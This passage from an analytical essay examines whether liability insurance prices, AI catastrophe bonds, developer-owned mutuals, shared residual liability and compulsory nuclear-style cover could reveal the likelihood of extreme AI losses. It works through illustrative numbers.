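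Exclusions that differ between layers also distort the estimate of the tail. Suppose the tail exponent is 1, but the top layer has an extra exclusion that removes half of its expected losses. The top layer's loss on line falls from 0.26% to 0.13%, while the layer below stays at 0.41%. An outsider who assumed both layers had the same terms would calculate an exponent of about 2.5 and conclude that very large losses were extremely rare, when the insurers had only declined to cover some of them.

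Fenwick suggests that companies could fill such gaps with "difference-in-conditions" cover, which pays when another policy's exclusion applies. They could buy it from a captive, an insurer they own themselves, but the premium would then be poor evidence about risk.

### What would the end of the world add to a premium?

A $10m share of the top layer is unlikely to bankrupt an insurer, but a disaster that also hit thousands of its other policies or destroyed its investments could. Suppose the insurer has $2bn of capital and the disaster costs it $5bn elsewhere. Its shareholders lose their $2bn whether or not it sold the developer $10m of cover, and the extra claim only leaves less money for everyone else it owes. So an insurer acting for its shareholders has no reason to charge for such a disaster.

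If the example tower's insurers came to believe there was a 1% chance each year of an AI accident costing $1bn, on top of the losses they already expected, the top layer's loss on line would rise from 0.26% to 1.26%. If they instead came to believe there was a 1% chance each year of AI killing everyone, it would fall slightly, to about 0.257%, because there would be no one left to file a claim if that happened.

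The risk load wouldn't rise much either. Shareholders demand a higher return for a risk they could avoid by investing elsewhere. No other investment would protect them from human extinction, so investing in an insurer is no worse in this respect than the alternatives.

The same reasoning applies to disasters short of extinction that destroy the insurers, the courts or the people who would sue. Trout calls existential risks obviously uninsurable, but argues that reducing survivable catastrophes should also reduce existential ones to the extent that the two are correlated. If so, the price of insuring against survivable catastrophes would be indirect evidence about the risk of extinction. But we would still need to know how many survivable catastrophes to expect for each fatal one, and we can't get that ratio from premiums.

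### Liability is broad, and some insurers are adding cover

Existing liability law can apply to many large AI harms. According to an article in Lawfare, companies owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. If a developer's negligence leads to deaths or property damage, the victims can already sue. Courts are now hearing what Ramakrishnan calls the first major batch of tort suits over AI models, including some over suicides.

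Liability could also expand. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim's case should reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan is one of the legal scholars leading the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union has extended its product liability law to software and AI, but withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

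Relatively few AI-related lawsuits seem to have reached insurers. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes Marsh's chief executive, who in October described "very limited claim activity to date". Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a nearly elevenfold rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, but many of those suits are about patents, copyright and privacy rather than accidents.

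Exclusions may also be weaker than they look. Trout notes that courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favor. A Marsh executive told analysts that it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses, which suggests that insurers and policyholders will argue for years about what "arising out of" AI means. Insurance Insider reports that falling prices have made insurers reluctant to exclude AI, presumably because customers can switch to another insurer.

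Some insurers are explicitly covering AI instead. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American ones still focus on exclusions. The insurer CFC added it to seven of its products in June 2026. HSB, part of Munich Re, now sells small businesses a policy that covers injuries from AI-controlled equipment. However, specialist AI policies have limits of at most $50m, so they restore cover only near the bottom of a tower.

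Even if the tower had no exclusions, the estimate would still need a large correction for harms the developer doesn't have to pay for. In the earlier example, the developer had to pay for one harm in five, and its policies covered half of those payments. If the policies covered all of them, the ceiling on harms would fall only from 2.6% to 1.3%, because four harms in five would still produce no claim.

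Changes in the law or in policy exclusions also make prices harder to compare over time. If courts began to hold the developer liable for two in five harms instead of one in five, the top layer's expected loss would double without AI becoming more dangerous. A new exclusion could lower the price at the same renewal and hide an increase in danger.

### Which harms could the top layer's price still limit?

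A single correction for all AI harms is too crude, because some are far more likely than others to become claims. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much this matters. Each row assumes that all of the 0.26% comes from that kind of harm, so the harms can't all reach their ceilings at once.

| Harm above $500m | Invented chance that it becomes a claim exhausting the tower | Highest yearly chance of harm that the price allows |
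|---|---|---|
| Accident that injures identifiable people | 50% | 0.52% |
| Faulty model update that disrupts thousands of businesses | 10% | 2.6% |
| Pathogen that a terrorist designs with a model's help | 2% | 13% |
| State cyberattack that uses a model to shut down a power grid | 0.5% | 52% |
| Event that destroys insurers or courts | 0% | No limit |

The first ceiling is useful because, if insurers with good information sold the top layer at these prices, an outsider could conclude that they expected such accidents from this developer less than once in 190 years. The accident might be a medical system that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose, or a fault that made a fleet of vehicles crash. The victims would be identifiable people with injuries and medical bills, and their lawyers would have one rich company to sue.

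In the case of the faulty update, contracts would leave much of the cost with the developer's customers, so the price of the developer's insurance is only part of the evidence. An outsider would learn more by adding up the prices of the customers' policies, provided those still covered AI.

The 13% ceiling on the yearly chance of a pathogen attack is practically useless, because few people would have guessed that one developer's models would cause an attack as often as every eight years. A victim's lawyers would have to prove that the terrorist couldn't have carried out the attack without the model, and that the developer should have prevented it. An underwriter who thought the lawyers would almost certainly fail could sell the top layer cheaply while believing that an attack was quite likely.

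## Could other instruments price losses above today's towers?

An instrument that paid out whenever an AI system caused enough harm, even if nobody won a lawsuit, would avoid this problem. Whoever priced it would have to consider both the pathogen attack and the accident.

Researchers have proposed several ways to pay for AI disasters too large for ordinary insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for frontier developers, special liability rules and government backstops. The table shows who would pay, and when, under four of the proposals.

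| Proposal | Who pays after a disaster | What triggers payment | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bond | Investors, who put up the money in advance | A court award, a measurable event or an industry-wide total of losses | $350m to $500m at first, perhaps $3bn to $5bn later |
| Mutual insurer | The developers, through a shared fund | A covered liability claim | $2bn or more, if a law requires it |
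| Shared residual liability | The other developers | Damages beyond one developer's means, or above a fixed sum | Whatever the other developers can pay |
| Compulsory cover on the nuclear model | Insurers, probably in a pool | Liability for a specified kind of AI disaster | A liability cap of up to about $200bn |

The proposals are mainly meant to compensate victims and make developers more careful. They could do both without producing a price from which outsiders can learn much about extreme losses.

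### Catastrophe bonds for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes adapting the bonds insurers use for hurricanes. A developer would set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold investors' money in safe assets, and pay investors a yearly coupon. If a disaster met the bond's definition, the vehicle would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage.

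Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an annual coupon of 10% to 14%, so at least 80% of the coupon would be risk load. If five leading developers each paid about $10m a year, their combined $50m could support a bond of $350m to $500m. The first bonds would therefore be no bigger than the example tower.

Part of each developer's coupon would depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent rating of its safety practices. This could reward careful developers, but the index's formula would set that part of the coupon, so an outsider who wanted the investors' own opinion would have to look at the rest of the coupon or at the bond's resale price.

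One such bond has already covered a single company's liability. In August 2018, investors put up $200m to insure the California utility PG&E against having to pay for other people's wildfire damage. According to Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)*, the bond covered part of a $500m layer that attached at $1.25bn, well above the top of the example tower. The modeled chance of any loss was 1.35% a year, and the expected loss was 1.01%. The sellers first suggested a coupon of 6% to 6.5% but had to raise it to 7.5% to attract investors.

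PG&E paid much more than that because the cover passed through a mutual insurer and a reinsurer, and other firms also took fees. Artemis' *PG&E’s wildfire cat bond cost it almost $27m per-year in premium* puts the total cost at $26.8m a year, or 13.4% of the limit. An outsider who treated that percentage as a probability of loss would have overestimated the modeled expected loss by a factor of 13.

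Traders marked the bond down in November 2018, the month the Camp fire broke out and six months before state investigators blamed PG&E's power lines for it. The price of a tradeable bond can therefore show investors' views much faster than a private insurance contract that renews once a year. But the traders were judging a fire that had already happened, which is easier than estimating the chance of a future one.

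### How much of the price is risk load?

Suppose the example developer sells a $1bn bond that pays the developer in full if it has a liability loss above $1bn. With a tail exponent of 1, the chance of that is 0.1% a year, so investors expect to lose $1m a year. Suppose they want a spread of 3%, or $30m a year, which is close to what Atlas Re A paid for a similar expected loss. Expected losses then account for a thirtieth of the spread, and the other 2.9 percentage points are risk load.

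If investors came to think the disaster was twice as likely but kept the same load, the spread would rise to 3.1%, about 3% higher than before. They might also increase the load, since Lane found that loads grew roughly with the square root of the chance of a loss. The table shows both cases.

| Yearly chance of a payout | Spread if the load stays at 2.9% | Spread if the load grows with the square root |
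|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.91% | 0.93% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.2% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

The 0.01% in the top row is the chance of a loss above $1bn if the tail exponent is 1.5. With a constant load, the two exponents give almost the same spread, even though the disaster is ten times as likely under one as under the other.

The price is much more sensitive if the load grows, but an outsider would have to know which rule investors were following to infer the chance of a payout. A spread of 4.3% implies a 0.2% chance under the square-root rule and a 1.4% chance under the constant one. The constant load may be more accurate for very remote risks, because investors often won't commit money for less than some minimum return.

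Spreads also move for reasons unrelated to the risk. If this bond's spread had fallen in line with the market's average multiple between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, it would have dropped from 3% to about 2.2%. That drop is eight times the change from doubling the risk.

A higher attachment point doesn't necessarily make a price more informative. An outsider who didn't know the load could conclude from the bond's price only that investors put the chance of a loss above $1bn at no more than 3%. That is a looser limit than the 1.26% ceiling that the top layer's price, after expenses, already set for any loss above $500m. If the bond's offering documents stated a modeled expected loss, as they do for hurricanes, the outsider would at least have one modeler's estimate of 0.1%.

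### Paying for harm instead of liability

A bond could add more by changing what counts as a loss. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

- A court award of damages would be accurate but slow, and it would miss every harm that the courts miss.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, would allow fast payment. The difficulty is knowing which events reliably indicate a catastrophe.
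- A total of AI-related losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible. It would also spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others.

They suggest combining triggers, for example by moving money into escrow when a specified failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. That would protect investors from false alarms, but investors would again lose nothing in a disaster for which no court held anyone liable.

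If one harm in ten becomes a claim against the developer, as assumed earlier, an outsider who didn't know the load could use the top layer's price to rule out only harms with a yearly chance above 12.6%. If the $1bn bond had a harm-based trigger, paying for any AI harm above $1bn, and investors still accepted 3%, the ceiling for harms of that size would fall to 3%.

Writing such a trigger is hard. After a pandemic, officials could count the deaths but might never establish whether an AI model had helped someone make the pathogen. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". PG&E's bond had a milder version of this problem. In another article on the deal, Artemis points out it is easy to tell when and how widely a wildfire burns, but much harder to build a trigger that detects who is liable. The bond therefore paid according to PG&E's actual liability.

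Bonds have another advantage for the largest losses, because investors hand over up front the money they could lose, while an insurer could go bankrupt before paying in full. Bond investors therefore have reason to charge even for a disaster that would bankrupt every insurer, if they expect money to be worth something afterward.

### Do investors know more than insurers?

A public bond sale would bring in people who don't work for insurers, and anyone could see the price. But investors would have no more data than insurers do. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* argues that bond markets, like insurance markets, will probably need loss data that hardly exist for AI. It suggests a substitute based on the US government's terrorism insurance program, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined bomb that contaminates the surrounding area. A similar exercise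 for AI could help investors estimate how much a disaster would cost them, but they would still have to guess its probability.

The market has taken on unfamiliar risks before. Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025) reports that insurers sold more than $5bn of bonds with some wildfire exposure in 2025, although investors had considered wildfires too difficult to model a few years earlier. But wildfires happen every year, so modelers can check their work, while nobody will be able to check a model of billion-dollar AI disasters for a long time.

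Trout reviews how insurers have priced catastrophes and finds that they do fairly well once they recognize a risk, even if they are unsure of its size, but badly when they haven't thought of it. Before September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterward, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Investors hadn't foreseen the attacks either, which suggests that adding them wouldn't help much with disasters nobody has imagined.

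Investors already consider some AI risks. In July 2026, Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* reported that the investment manager Man Group thought existing cyber bonds should withstand the turbulence around Anthropic's Mythos model, because they cover single events and attach at high losses. Man Group's view was based on how the contracts work, so it is little help in estimating how often Mythos might cause a large attack.

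An AI bond might also find few buyers and rarely trade. The Geneva Association's study of cyber catastrophe bonds found that investors had pressed for a format that is easier to resell, and it asks whether the market is ready for a large expansion. The $1bn bond in the example would be more than four times the size of the average deal in the second quarter of 2026, when 48 deals raised $11.3bn, according to Artemis. If a few funds held the whole bond and rarely sold, its price could go months without reflecting changes in investors' views.

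Hurricane risk appeals to investors partly because it has little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices the same day. Reti and Weil reply that investors could also bet against technology stocks. That might bring in more buyers, but the spread would then depend partly on the cost of the bet.

They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Like an insurer's refusal, this would be weak evidence because it could have other causes. Investors might dislike the trigger or doubt that they could resell the bonds.

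### An insurer that the developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that AI developers, who know more about their systems than investors do, form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because members would pay for each other's disasters, the mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared safety research. Most lawsuits settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong, so the incident reviews would give the mutual's underwriters information about causes that they couldn't get from settlements.

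Developers may not buy this much cover voluntarily. Trout proposes a law that would require the few leading developers to carry about $2bn or more of cover for named catastrophes and bar them from using their own captive insurers. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to set up a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual would.

A mutual could hold one fund for all its members. Under Kreps's equations, with the same returns as before, keeping $2bn ready costs at least $137m a year. If five developers split that, each would pay about $27m, or 1.4% of the limit, compared with 6.9% for a developer on its own. The price would be lower only because the members share capital, and a disaster that used the whole fund would leave nothing for a second one in the same year.

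The mutual's premiums would be hard to interpret, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members. It could charge 5% of the limit at the start of the year and give most of it back if nothing went wrong. Outsiders would also get one joint estimate instead of many separate ones, and the people making it may share the same optimism. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Trout uses this to argue for compulsory insurance, but it is also a reason to distrust a price set by those developers. The later proposal tries to limit the problem by requiring any insurer to have a high rating for financial strength.

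### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI developers liable for damages that another developer can't pay, without requiring an insurer. If one developer could pay only $20bn of a $50bn judgment, the others would owe the remaining $30bn. A formula would set each one's share according to its risk, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue.

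Such a rule has no price before a disaster, and the formula would mostly measure size. But it could create prices indirectly by giving each developer a new reason to insure against its rivals' mistakes. A contract covering that risk would attach at the point where the developer that made the mistake ran out of money. If that developer were Anthropic, which has about $131bn on hand, the contract would cover losses far above any existing tower. Few insurers would sell it, but even a small contract would give outsiders a price for losses at a level where none exists today.

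The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its competitors will pay for part of the damage. Friedman replies that the others needn't pay until the responsible company has nothing left, so that company would face the same maximum loss as it does now. The public already bears whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay, and unlike the public, rival developers could monitor each other and demand changes.

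But bankrupting a developer could be harmful if, for example, it was close to a safety breakthrough. Friedman therefore also considers having the other companies start paying once losses reach a fixed sum. That would weaken the responsible company's incentives, so the others might lend it the money instead.

### Compulsory cover with a high cap

Trout's 2024 proposal borrows from nuclear power law. A developer would be liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, even if the developer had been careful. Lawmakers could define these events by their cost, the technical failure, the kind of threat, or the people and infrastructure affected. Nobody else would be liable, which would let insurers commit more capacity to the developer. The law would cap the liability and require the developer to insure it.

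Broader developer liability and a ban on exclusions could make the top layer's price more informative without adding coverage to the tower. If the developer had to pay for nine harms in ten and the law banned exclusions, the ceiling on the yearly chance of harm above $500m would fall from 2.6% to 0.29%. Victims would still have to show that the AI system caused their harm, so the improvement would be smaller for a terrorist attack than for an accident.

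The insurance requirement wouldn't achieve this by itself. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that compulsory insurance will stop tracking risk if developers aren't held liable for the harms they cause. Friedman says much the same about shared liability.

A legal cap might make developers careless about losses above it. Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps what a developer can lose, so a legal cap set well above that point, with insurance behind it, would be an improvement. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than $200bn would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly lead them to do less.

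Compulsory insurance could also come with disclosure. Weil wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and to be liable if these are false. A published assessment could cover losses far above the policy limit. The insurer would pay no claims on those losses, though, so its only stake in assessing them correctly would be the penalty for a false assessment.

Weil also argues that courts should award punitive damages for near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that almost happened. Insurers would then have to consider a $1tn disaster when pricing a $500m tower, because a near miss could produce a claim within the tower's limits. Insurers that used the new punitive damages exclusion would not have to do this.

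### Every fund runs out

In late November 2026, Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* put the catastrophe bond market at $67.6bn. If all of it had covered AI, it would have paid for less than 7% of a $1tn loss. Insuring a $200bn liability cap in full would take up to a fifth of the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers. The price of any such fund would again be the same no matter how far a loss exceeded the fund's limit.

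Governments can add more money, but the amount is also limited. Tran describes an international nuclear convention that stacks at least €700m of private insurance, €500m from the national government and €300m from member states jointly. The €1.5bn total is a small fraction of the cost of Fukushima. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a similar stack for AI, with private insurance at the bottom, an industry pool above it and federal reinsurance at the top. A government can set its price for political reasons, so the layer covering the largest losses could have the least informative price. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help governments set these premiums, but thinks the markets need considerable work first.

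A bond's threshold can be much higher than the amount of money in it. Investors could put up $100m and lose it only if AI caused more than $100bn of harm in a year. If harms followed the example curve with a tail exponent of 1, that would happen once in 100,000 years, and the expected loss would be $1,000 a year. With the same 2.9% load, the investors would receive about $2.9m a year. If they decided this much harm was ten times as likely, they would ask for another $9,000 a year.
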